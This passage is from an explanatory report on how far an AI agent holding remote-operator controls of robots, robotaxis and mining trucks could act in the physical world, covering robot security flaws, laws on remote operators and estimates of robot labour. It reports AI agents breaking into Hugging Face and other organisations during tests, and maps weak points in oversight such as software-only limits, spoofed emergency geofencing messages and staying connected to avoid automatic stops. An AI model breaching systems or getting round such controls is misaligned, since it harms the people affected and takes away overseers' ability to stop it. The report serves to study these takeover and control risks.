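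By September, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had reported a different flaw in those newer models. It gave an intruder complete control of the Go2, the larger B2 robot dog, and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports the researchers' warning that one infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range, with no person involved. The disclosure included no count of exposed robots. The flaw was still present in the robots' software on 20 September. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, according to iTiger's *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities*. It also replied that the robots work offline by default, but this doesn't fully answer the researchers, because a Bluetooth attack needs no internet connection. Keeping the robots offline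 would still hinder an AI in a distant data centre, which would first need control of something nearby, such as a phone or another robot.

The third disclosure, in August 2026, concerned two flaws in the programmable G1. Either could let an intruder run their own software on the robot, and one could give them the highest level of access to the computer that controls its walking. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, Unitree had already closed a related path in July that let the owner of one G1 access other people's G1s. But The Hacker News could not confirm that any released update fixed these two flaws. An intruder with the highest level of access might be able to change the onboard controller as well as send it commands, and so remove some of the limits on an ordinary operator.

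Cars have had similar problems. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to update their software, after two researchers showed that they could interfere with a moving Jeep from a distance.

People found these flaws and in several cases told the manufacturer, so the public record contains more about those who wanted the flaws fixed than about anyone who found one and kept quiet. A hijacked robot vacuum driving around at noon might attract no attention, but the owner of a humanoid would presumably notice it getting up.

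### AI agents that broke into computer systems in 2026

AI agents have entered real computer systems without permission, though none of the reports cited here describes an agent taking control of a machine that moves. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

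The incidents still matter for robots because remote operators also work through computer systems. Waymo's assistants and Rio Tinto's truck controllers send instructions through company software, and an agent that can break into one company's systems might be able to break into another's. It would face obstacles that Hugging Face's servers may not have had, such as a private network at a mine or a login that requires a physical device.

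According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test was scored. This is worrying because nobody had asked them to do it, but it isn't evidence that AI agents look for physical bodies. An agent might do the same to a robot company if the company's data would help it with a task.

An agent could also reach other people's machines while doing legitimate work. Azdoufal wanted to steer only his own vacuum cleaner, but DJI's servers let him reach thousands of others. Unitree's cloud service had a similar fault until July 2026. A language model agent asked to connect its owner's robot could find such a fault without trying to break in, and it might continue with the task instead of stopping to report the fault.

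## What would limit an AI that held the controls?

An AI agent that had gained an operator's controls, by permission or otherwise, would still be controlling a machine that other people designed and have to keep running. The machine might be unable to carry out a command, its software might reject it, or somebody nearby could switch the machine off. Some of these limits are much easier to remove than others. The agent could not make a robot heavier by sending it a message, but it might be able to change a speed limit set only in software.

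### Hardware, onboard software and servers

Hardware limits are the hardest to remove because someone would have to visit the machine with tools to change them. For example, NEO weighs 30 kilograms, and most factory arms sit behind a fence. A stop button is also a hardware limit if it cuts power to the motors through its own wiring. If it only sends a request to the robot's computer, an intruder who controls the computer can ignore the request.

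Most of the limits the self-driving companies describe seem to be in onboard software. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks can't be steered or braked remotely. But each truck's own computer already controls the steering and brakes electronically. The trucks lack only a path from the remote link to those controls, which Aurora could presumably add in a software update. Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving is probably onboard too, because the car's own driving system grants the operator control. Anyone able to send the fleet an update could lift such a limit, though an operator at the console could not.

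Other limits, such as which tools an account may use and which car it is assigned, are set on the company's servers. An administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's login, could change them without touching a vehicle.

| Limit | Where it probably is | Who could change it | Would it hold against an operator acting in bad faith? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, strength and reach | Hardware | Someone working on the machine | Yes |
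| Stop button wired to the motors' power | Hardware | Someone working on the machine | Yes, if a person can reach it |
| No remote steering or braking | Onboard software | The maker | Yes |
| Tesla's 10 mph cap | Onboard software | The maker | Yes for steering, but not for a change of destination |
| Refusal to drive into an obstacle | Onboard software | The maker | Usually |
| Refusal to act on a false fact | Onboard software | The maker | Only if the car can check the fact |
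| Stop when the link fails | Onboard software | The maker | No, because the operator can stay connected |
| Account permissions and choice of vehicle | Company server | Administrators | Yes, within what the account allows |
| Orders to report a poor connection | Staff rules | Managers | No |

The table covers an AI with only an operator's access. An AI that reached the update system could remove any limit set in onboard software. The flaws that researchers found in Unitree's G1 might let an AI do the same on a single robot.

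### Refusals and stop buttons

The companies seem to have designed their vehicles' refusals mainly for operators who make mistakes. Zoox told Markey that even if a remote worker's picture is out of date, the robotaxi will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". That covers a worker who suggests a lane that was clear a second ago, but it may not cover a false answer like the one that preceded the school bus incident in Austin.

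McNamara wrote that Waymo tests every software release to confirm that its cars refuse unsafe paths. This safeguard is useful because an update could accidentally weaken that refusal. But the check he describes concerns only paths. To test how well a car handles false answers, Waymo would have to feed it some and measure how often it detects them.

Under the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, a machine with wireless controls must stop automatically when it no longer receives correct signals, and most machinery must also have an emergency stop. Neither rule depends on the operator's good intentions. However, the automatic stop responds to missing or faulty signals, so a harmful command sent as a correct signal would not trigger it.

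Stopping is harder for a machine that has to balance. An excavator stays upright without power, but a humanoid falls over and may land on the person who pressed the stop button. Makers therefore have a reason to let software lower the robot before cutting the power, much as Tau's technicians can make their robots lie down. But the stop then depends on the robot's computer again. A maker could add a timer in separate hardware that cuts the power a few seconds later, whatever the computer does.

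### When the link drops

Self-driving cars are supposed to reach a minimal risk condition if they lose contact, but companies describe this condition differently. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars stop in a safe position, moving to one if necessary. If staff cannot solve the problem remotely, the car waits there and Motional may send someone. Nuro promises only "a safe state". Tesla's letter to Markey does not describe what the car does if the link fails during remote driving.

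The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raises a fair objection to all of this. A car that pulls over by itself has to find its way off the road without advice, but it may have requested advice because it could not determine how to proceed. In that case, it would have to stop where it was.

Pulling over can also do harm, even without a hostile operator. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over as a safety manoeuvre, without detecting that she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about six metres.

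Stopping the machine when it loses its link protects people if the operator disappears. But an AI operator could avoid triggering the stop by staying connected, or disconnect on purpose to block a road.

Having a robot stop when it loses its connection is still useful against a hostile AI, because it lets other people intervene from a distance. A mobile phone company could suspend the SIM cards in a fleet, or a cloud provider could shut down the servers running the AI, but either would have to know that something was wrong. The phone company carries encrypted messages and can't easily tell a harmful command from a harmless one, so it would probably act only when the fleet's owner or the police asked. Cutting the connection would do little against an AI running on the robot's own computer, unless the robot's software stops the robot when it goes offline.

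### People, batteries and repairs

Anyone can confine a robot vacuum cleaner by shutting a door. A car is harder to restrain, but in 2023 activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Emergency workers in California have a better method, because rules the state adopted in April 2026 give them access to a manual override, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A police officer in Austin had already shown that a person at the scene can take over when he moved a Waymo car himself.

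Owners can switch a robot off or remove its battery whatever the operator intends, but they have to notice the problem first. A NEO owner who expects a remote worker to be moving the robot has little reason to be suspicious. At Rio Tinto's mines, the people best placed to intervene may be far away in Perth, though visitors' cars carry an emergency button.

Most walking robots drain their batteries within hours. 1X advertises about four hours on a charge for NEO. Unitree gives about two hours for the G1 and one to two for a standard Go2, and Boston Dynamics gives around 90 minutes for Spot. These are the makers' own figures, and a robot runs for less time if it carries a load or its battery is ageing.

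A slow AI would get even less out of each charge. At the speeds measured in Anthropic's tests, steering a robot dog 8 metres means 16 seconds of walking and 40 to 120 seconds of waiting for commands. A robot with a two-hour battery could therefore cover

$$8\text{ m} \times \frac{7200\text{ s}}{56\text{ to }136\text{ s}} \approx 420\text{ to }1{,}030\text{ m}$$

before it needed charging. (Standing uses less power than walking, so the real distance would be somewhat longer.) That is enough to explore a building, but the robot would soon need a charger, and an agent that planned badly could strand it on the way back.

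Cars last longer on a charge but are used much more heavily. In February 2026 Waymo's 3,000 cars drove over 4 million miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day. The electric Jaguars that have made up most of the fleet had an official range of around 240 miles when new. The average car therefore uses most of a full charge every day, and people at the depot generally plug it in.

People also clean and repair the machines. McNamara lists mechanics, electricians for the chargers, cleaners and other service staff, security guards and depot managers among the hundreds of jobs that Waymo supports in the cities it serves, and he says that the remote assistants are few by comparison. People also have to retrieve some cars from the street, as they did after up to about 60 stops during the San Francisco power cut. Makers of humanoids seldom publish how long their robots run between repairs.

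If an AI openly took over a robotaxi fleet, depot workers could refuse to plug the cars in, and most of the cars would run out of power within a day or two. Mining trucks and excavators would likewise run out of fuel. The need for maintenance would therefore strongly limit a long rebellion. It would hardly limit hidden misuse, because workers would keep charging the cars if they believed the AI was doing its job. It also wouldn't prevent quick harm, because a car needs only a few seconds of battery power to run a stop sign.

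### Stopping one robot or a whole fleet

A person who wants to stop a single Tau robot has to reach it or contact its operator. A company that runs thousands of machines from one platform can stop them all from an office, but an intruder who gets into that platform could misuse them all.

The fault that exposed thousands of DJI's robot vacuums was on the company's servers, so DJI could also work on it centrally, without visiting anyone's home. If the owner of a programmable Unitree G1 keeps it offline, an intruder has to get near it, but Unitree can't switch it off either. If a hundred owners each gave an AI agent control of their own G1, somebody would have to find and stop each robot separately.

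When a fleet is on the road, it matters how quickly the company reacts. Waymo's cars together drive about 400 miles a minute on average, so if the company took ten minutes to notice a bad command, the fleet would drive about 4,000 miles in that time. Only some of the cars would have received the command, but a false instruction for a whole region could reach hundreds at once.

California's new rules require companies to direct their vehicles out of an emergency area within two minutes and to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, Transport Topics reports. The two-minute rule involves an "emergency geofencing message", an instruction for vehicles to leave or avoid a place. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, the message can come by any commonly available means and can identify the place by its street address.

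That makes the system easy for a fire chief to use, and perhaps for an impostor as well. The definition does not specify how a company should check who sent the message. An AI that convincingly imitated an emergency dispatcher might clear robotaxis from a district without an operator's account. The companies could prevent this by calling the dispatcher back on a known number, but that would use some of the two minutes.

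Backup systems also complicate a shutdown. Waymo has four remote assistance centres, and if one fails, its software passes the work to the others. Zoox can also transfer sessions between centres. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but if a company ran copies of one faulty AI model in all its centres, closing one centre would just send its cars' questions to the other copies.

The company would have to withdraw the model everywhere and replace it with people. Waymo's fleet needed about 70 trained assistants on duty at any time in February. A company that had already dismissed its assistants might have no good choice except to park the cars. It should also make sure the AI can't give that order itself, because an agent that could order a fleet to stop might be able to order it to start again.

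Regulators can also stop a fleet, though more slowly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash in San Francisco, and Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide. Under the new rules, the state can also take smaller steps, such as limiting a company's fleet size, its cars' speed, or where and in what weather they drive. All of these measures depend on the company obeying the law and still having control of its vehicles.

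### What the law requires of a remote operator

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's staff published their report in spring 2026, though some federal requirements affect it. Zoox told Markey that the exemption it received from the national road safety agency expressly allows remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. Waymo mentioned in its letter a Commerce Department rule against security risks from foreign vehicle technology. Neither sets a general standard for whoever provides the assistance, whether a person or a program.

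The clearest change since then has come from California, which adopted new rules on 28 April (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules define both a remote driver and a remote assistant as "a natural person". Remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence. The licence clause does not specify which country must issue it, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines may qualify. Remote drivers also need a state permit and a safe driving record, including ten years without a conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. These requirements cover cars in commercial service as well as test cars, according to the California DMV's text on deployment.

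A language model therefore cannot be a remote driver or a remote assistant in California. But the rules may not cover a model in a data centre that answers the cars' questions. It would do an assistant's job without meeting the definition of one, and the licence and training requirements apply only to people. The manufacturer could argue that the model was part of the automated driving system, even though it ran outside the car.

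The DMV might reject that argument. If the DMV accepted it, the manufacturer would presumably have to include the model in its safety case. A safety case argues, with evidence, that the vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk, and the evidence has to cover AI safety and cybersecurity. A company could avoid the problem by having the model draft answers for a licensed person to approve. That would probably satisfy the definition even if the person approved nearly everything with little thought.

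The California DMV's new rules also require every remote driver and assistant to be able to immobilise a vehicle, and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. An honest operator needs this to follow a firefighter's instructions, but one acting in bad faith could use it to block a lane. The car's software would be unlikely to reject the command, because stopping is also its default response to uncertainty. The rules do not specify whether the stop must work on any car or only on one that has requested help. If a company made it work on any car, its assistants would gain a power that Waymo's ordinary assistants did not appear to have in February.

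The safety case must describe how the company manages cyber risks. It must also give the average and maximum delays between car and assistant, with evidence that the system copes with them, but it does not have to meet a fixed limit on delay. In 2018, California had already required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles met industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). That wording might not cover a harmful command sent from a genuine account.

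Germany allows remote driving, for now as an experiment. An ordinance in force since 1 December 2025 permits trials for five years under one national approval system, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* notes that Vay will be able to deliver cars to customers' doors this way. *Germany*, a guide to the ordinance by the law firm Bird & Bird, says that a human driver controls the vehicle from a control centre and that the vehicle must stay in an approved area. Soliton Systems' *Teleoperation Takes the Wheel* says that video must arrive within 200 milliseconds. Soliton sells equipment for remote driving, so it has an interest in strict technical requirements.

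Since 2021, German law has required self-driving cars to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the car or approve a manoeuvre. The car must enter a minimal risk condition by itself if the radio link fails or somebody gains unauthorised access to it. An authorised AI that misbehaved would not trigger this response.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 provides for licensed companies to oversee journeys with nobody in charge inside the car, but the government did not plan to bring it fully into effect until the second half of 2027. Under the government's code of practice for trials, a licensed safety driver or operator should be ready to take over, either from inside the vehicle or from elsewhere. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to ban remote driving beyond the operator's line of sight unless a company had special permission.

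The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles allow a remote "intervention operator" but forbid that person from driving. The Chinese transport ministry's December 2023 guidelines let driverless taxis use remote safety staff. A compulsory Chinese cybersecurity standard for new vehicle types took effect in January 2026.

| Place | Must the operator be a licensed human? | Stop function | Security requirement |
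|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No general rule for remote assistance in spring 2026 | No general rule for remote assistance | No general rule for remote assistance |
| California | Yes, for remote drivers and assistants | Operator must be able to stop the car | Part of the safety case |
| Germany, driverless cars | Must be a human with set qualifications | Operator can deactivate the car, and it stops if the link fails | Protected radio link |
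| United Kingdom, trials | Yes, under the code of practice | Operator must be able to take over | Expected by the code |
| European Union | A person, with licensing left to member states | Car must reach a safe stop by itself | UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity |
| China | Human safety staff | Car must reach a safe state in the national pilot scheme | National standard |

These rules apply to road vehicles. Operating a household humanoid or robot dog requires no driving licence, and an owner who lets an AI operate one at home needs no permit from California's DMV.

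Rules about the operator also work partly by giving a person something to lose. A remote driver in California can lose a permit after a bad crash, but a language model has no permit or driving record, so the pressure falls on the company. Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* that police can now cite the company when its driverless cars break traffic law. A citation may persuade the company to withdraw a careless model, but it comes after the violation and gives a model acting in bad faith no obvious reason to stop.

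## Would the machines available today be enough to matter?

Several writers on AI risk think existing machines would give an AI agent at an operator's controls a useful start on physical work. Their critics answer that the machines are too few and too clumsy, that people have to keep them running, and that an AI could more easily hire people.

### From remote work to physical work

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, took up the question of how AI could be dangerous without bodies in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes about $10^{30}$ calculations and that running one copy takes about $10^{14}$ a second. The computing power that trained it could then supply

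$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds}$$

of work, or roughly 300 million years. Spread over one year, that is several hundred million copies, which Karnofsky compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

He expects companies to put many of these copies in charge of cars and robots because it would be profitable. He also lists operating robots remotely, earning money and recruiting people among the things AIs could do for themselves. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could act on Earth only through the internet. He thinks those people would be worth worrying about even though none of them would be physically present here.

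In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with Open Philanthropy, ranked the steps AI could take by how fast it could take them. Software comes first, because a better program can run on every existing chip at once. AI then operates the equipment that already accepts remote commands. When the interviewer doubted that current robots were dexterous enough, Shulman added that there were not many of them either, and that hands were probably the scarcest part.

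Shulman's next step therefore relies on people. Untrained workers wear smartphones on headsets, and the AI watches through the cameras and talks them through each movement. Meanwhile, car factories switch to making robots. The world makes over 60 million cars a year, and he estimates that the same mass would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. (At 1.5 tonnes per car, that is 90 kilograms per robot.) Existing robots have only a small part in this account, mainly at the beginning.

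Karnofsky and Shulman both assume AI that matches people at remote work, while Isola considers a nearer future. Engineers now mostly build a robot's intelligence for one type of machine and run it on the machine itself, so improvements spread slowly. AI companies already have the infrastructure to run a general-purpose model for millions of users, and when that model improves, every connected robot it can operate improves too. Isola's main point is that robot intelligence could therefore reach existing machines much faster than factories could build new ones.

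He concedes that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than purpose-built systems, and that their unreliability matters most where a mistake is dangerous. He suspects that both the poor performance and the slow replies can be overcome but doesn't explain how. Some evidence supports him. GPT-6.2 Astra came out within about three months of the original GPT-6 Astra and did far better with the same simulated robot in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test.

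### Too few and too clumsy

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that more intelligence would not fix robots' hands. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while a hand on NASA's Robonaut 2 can lift 9 and the Shadow hand only 4. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand has 17 touch sensors and one of Unitree's has 94. Better hands will need new sensors and artificial muscles. AI could help design them, but somebody would still have to test whether a material survives a month of hard use.

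Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that simple hands can do a lot under intelligent control. People who have lost an arm do farm work and welding with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays that makes much the same case, gives the example of working in mittens, where most tasks would be possible but slow. People can also change the work to suit the machine, for instance by bolting a tool directly onto a robot arm so that nothing has to grip it.

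A reader of Inference Magazine gave a different reply, arguing that people learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so an AI that could not do the same would hardly count as superintelligent. On this view, a superintelligent AI could skip years of research into robot software and operate the robot directly.

These replies show that a clumsy body can do useful things, but they don't show that it is worth using. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites the demonstration in which a person operated 1X's NEO as evidence that the body can do housework. It can, but very slowly. The labour market offers another clue. Many people would operate robots remotely for low wages, and very few companies hire them to do so. If today's bodies were good at general work, this would be a cheap way to bring in labour from abroad. (The clue is weaker for the newest robots, which have become much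 cheaper.)

The number of robots is less disputed. *The AI Industrial Explosion* accepts that the world has nowhere near enough robot bodies to automate today's production, and Binder starts his forecast from "near zero". Both expect factories to make up the shortage within several years of AI becoming able to do all remote work.

### How many workers are today's humanoids worth?

A rough estimate of the labour available from humanoid robots multiplies four inputs:

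$$W = N \times \frac{h}{8} \times s \times p$$

Here $W$ is the equivalent number of people working eight hours a day, $N$ is the number of robots that accept direct control, $h$ is the hours each robot can work in a day, $s$ is its speed relative to a person, and $p$ is the share of jobs it completes.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. If that rate held from 2024 through 2026, they made about 4,000 in 2024 and 64,000 in 2026, or about 84,000 over the three years. Nobody seems to have published a measured count for late 2026, or typical working hours and speeds for robots controlled by an AI. The values below are therefore assumptions, some better supported than others.

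| Input | Low case | High case | Reason for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, $N$ | 3,000 | 80,000 | Low: only the robots now doing useful work, on Zhou's estimate. High: nearly all those made since 2024, if the trend held and all accept direct control |
| Hours a day, $h$ | 2 | 16 | Low: one charge of a Unitree G1. High: somebody swaps the batteries promptly |
| Speed, $s$ | 0.05 | 0.5 | Low: close to GPT-6 Astra standing up bottles, if a person needs 12 seconds. High: faster than NEO under a human operator |
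| Success, $p$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | Low: a guess for unfamiliar real rooms. High: GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in simulation, after practice |

The low case gives

$$3{,}000 \times \frac{2}{8} \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 7.5$$

full-time workers in the whole world, and the high case gives

$$80{,}000 \times \frac{16}{8} \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 48{,}000$$

The high case is 6,400 times the low one. The largest source of uncertainty is the number of controllable robots, which accounts for a factor of about 27. Speed accounts for a factor of 10, hours for 8 and success for 3.

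A better AI would help most in the low case. If the 3,000 robots worked around the clock at human speed without ever failing, they would replace 9,000 people instead of seven or eight. If 80,000 robots performed equally well, they would replace 240,000 people, only five times the high case. Beyond that, more labour would require more robots. This limits Isola's argument, since a software update can make every connected robot faster and more successful overnight but can't increase the number of robots.

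The formula also flatters an unreliable robot by treating a failed job as merely wasted time. Somebody has to pick up the broken dish. If each failure costs people $c$ times the work of the job itself, the last term becomes

$$p - (1-p)c$$

Suppose each failure creates as much work as a success saves ($c = 1$). The high case then falls from 48,000 workers to 16,000. The low case becomes negative, with the robots creating work for about 22 people. The success rate therefore determines whether the robots help at all, although it has the narrowest range in the table.

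### Why cars and mining trucks don't become general workers

The road and mining fleets are larger or stronger than the humanoids, but most physical work needs hands. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on industries and occupations to estimate the share that does, in an economy that makes only what it needs to build more robots and chips. Such an economy is mostly construction, machining and other heavy industry. More than half the tasks either disappear or need only a remote worker. Another 8% involve looking at something or reading an instrument, 6% involve operating machines such as cars and cranes, and the remaining 33% involve moving about and using hands.

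Vehicles cover part of the 6%. A robotaxi can carry an electrician to a broken transformer but can't open the cabinet, and adding more robotaxis wouldn't help. Similarly, a mining truck can't load itself.

An AI that took over these controls would also add little labour, because the machines are already working. Rio Tinto's 360 driverless trucks need about 14 controllers at a time if each controller handles 25. An AI that replaced them would supply the labour of about 14 people, because the trucks' own software already does the driving. An AI that replaced Waymo's remote assistants in February would have supplied the labour of about 70 people, though it would also have had a great deal of influence over where the vehicles went.

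Drones and robot dogs suit the 8% better. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 16 million drones and 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and many of these can carry a camera to a gauge or a roof. They are much more plentiful than humanoids, so machines that an AI could use to see may be far less scarce than machines it could use to handle objects.

The world's 5 million factory robots are the best reason to think an estimate based on humanoids is too low. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that an intelligent operator could give these arms varied work without the custom engineering that now costs several times as much as the arm. If one arm in 50 could do general work as well as a person, that would add up to 100,000 workers, about twice the high case for humanoids. But most arms would first need cameras, a live connection and someone to bring them parts, and an arm that switched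 to new work would stop doing its old job.

### Who would keep the machines running?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as one that could keep running and copying itself if every human died. The AI systems would need robots to repair the power stations and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon wafers and make new chips. She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

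The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at under 10%. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), he and Cotra disagree mainly about whether robots lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra thinks brains are the bigger problem, as she believes they were for self-driving cars. Lee argues that a robot isn't worth having if an elbow motor wears out after a week and the whole machine has to go back to the factory, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Six years earlier, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company he visited has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he doesn't know exactly why.

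Lee also doubts that AI systems would have all the necessary knowledge. He thinks restarting the chip factories might take decades if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, because so much of the skill was never written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on those skills because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error.

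For the present, they are much closer. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee didn't object. Suppose the number is 10 million and a third of their work needs hands, as in the heavy-industry estimate. At the high-case rate of 0.6 workers per robot, replacing that third would take

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{3 \times 0.6} \approx 5.6 \text{ million}$$

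humanoids, about 70 times as many as the high case assumes. At the low-case rate it would take 1.3 billion. This is a crude calculation built on a guess, but the shortage is large enough to survive a good deal of error.

In reply to the objection that AI would depend on people, Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could gain lasting control of the world while people still did key physical tasks for them. That seems right, since a government also rules through people who do physical work for it, such as repairing power lines. But an AI would have to keep the people it relied on willing or afraid, and they would have bargaining power as long as nobody could replace them.

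A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, suggested that politicians consider preserving that power by banning robots that could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. Lee had written that few if any robots could do these jobs.

Karnofsky, Shulman, Cotra and Binder have all worked for or with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Karnofsky took his computing figures from a report by Cotra. Their agreement should therefore count for less than if they had reached the same view independently.

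### Hiring people instead

An AI with money can hire a person to deliver a parcel instead of using a robot. RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in early February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. According to Heise's *Rent a human*, an agent can search the profiles through a software connection, choose someone by skill or location and message them. The site claims to have over 500,000 registered people in more than a hundred countries. If each worked one hour a day, they would supply as much labour as 62,500 full-time workers, more than the high case for humanoids.

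There is much less work than that on offer. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* counted more than 11,000 advertisements for jobs such as counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. That is roughly one for every 45 people registered. Heise found that humans had written some of the requests and that some were nonsense. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. However, one agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. The company's own account, Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, also mentions an experiment with a laundromat managed by AI.

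People are also cheaper for most jobs at present. Tau spends $50,000 on each of its robots, which would pay for 1,667 hours of human work at $30 an hour. At the high-case rates, a robot does 4.8 hours' worth of human work a day and takes almost a year to pay for itself. At the low-case rates, it takes 228 years. The $30,000 robot in Binder's example pays for itself in six weeks, but only because he assumes it works around the clock and does as much per hour as a person.

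Running the AI also costs money. In Robocurve's bottle test, GPT-6 Astra used $12.72 of processing to do about four minutes' work, or around $190 an hour. An AI that wanted cheap labour would do better to pay a person $30 an hour and use its processing for something else. This comparison may not hold for long, because the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, as Binder notes.

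Shulman describes a more ambitious version, in which AI directs a large part of the workforce. He estimates that hand movements account for about a tenth of the work people now do, and that even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and making decisions. If AI took over the thinking, far more people could spend the whole day on physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that workers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Cotra and Lee discuss a similar arrangement with cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks it will be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, and hopes people would refuse it.

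AI could hire people instead of using robots, which weakens the case that robots matter but doesn't make AI any safer. Karnofsky's argument includes human helpers from the start, so it would be only slightly weaker if the robots turned out to be useless. But a hired worker, unlike a robot, can ask what a job is for, turn it down or tell a friend about it. Robots would therefore be worth their higher cost mainly for work that people wouldn't knowingly do, or for places they can't go.

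### What growth in numbers or skill would change

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would pass a million a year in 2028. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want robots for research or marketing. They look instead at what a factory needs. The tightest constraint is the supply of reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A basic humanoid needs six of one kind, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, so the limit is

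$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000$$

humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any. Dexterous hands would lower this limit. Tesla's current design has about 50 powered joints in each hand, and if most makers followed it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

Gear makers can expand, though, and a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, makers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. In the upper range, one year's output could match the 5.6 million robots calculated above. Those robots would have to be as good as the high case assumes, and people would have to keep repairing them.

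Skill could change the picture sooner, because reliability builds up over a long job. If a chore has ten steps and the robot completes each one 95% of the time, it finishes the chore in

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes 90%. Allowing for the cost of failures as before, that small improvement multiplies the robot's useful work by four. An update to the model could deliver it to every connected robot within days, and this is where Isola's argument is most convincing.

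Neither kind of growth would necessarily end the dependence on people. Lee expects simple specialised robots to take over 95–99% of many jobs, with a person doing the rest. Binder points out that if people have to do only one task in 20, the same workforce can support twenty times the production, and a hundred times if they have to do only one in 100. An AI-run economy could therefore grow enormous and still stop if the people walked out. Lee adds that the last 1% is spread around the world, so a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile.

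Lee would change his mind if humanoids became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands were still poor. Cotra wants someone to go through the whole chain that keeps AI running, from mines to power stations, and count how many people it still needs each year. She thinks the difference between a million and a thousand matters a great deal, because an AI might be able to bribe or coerce a thousand people.
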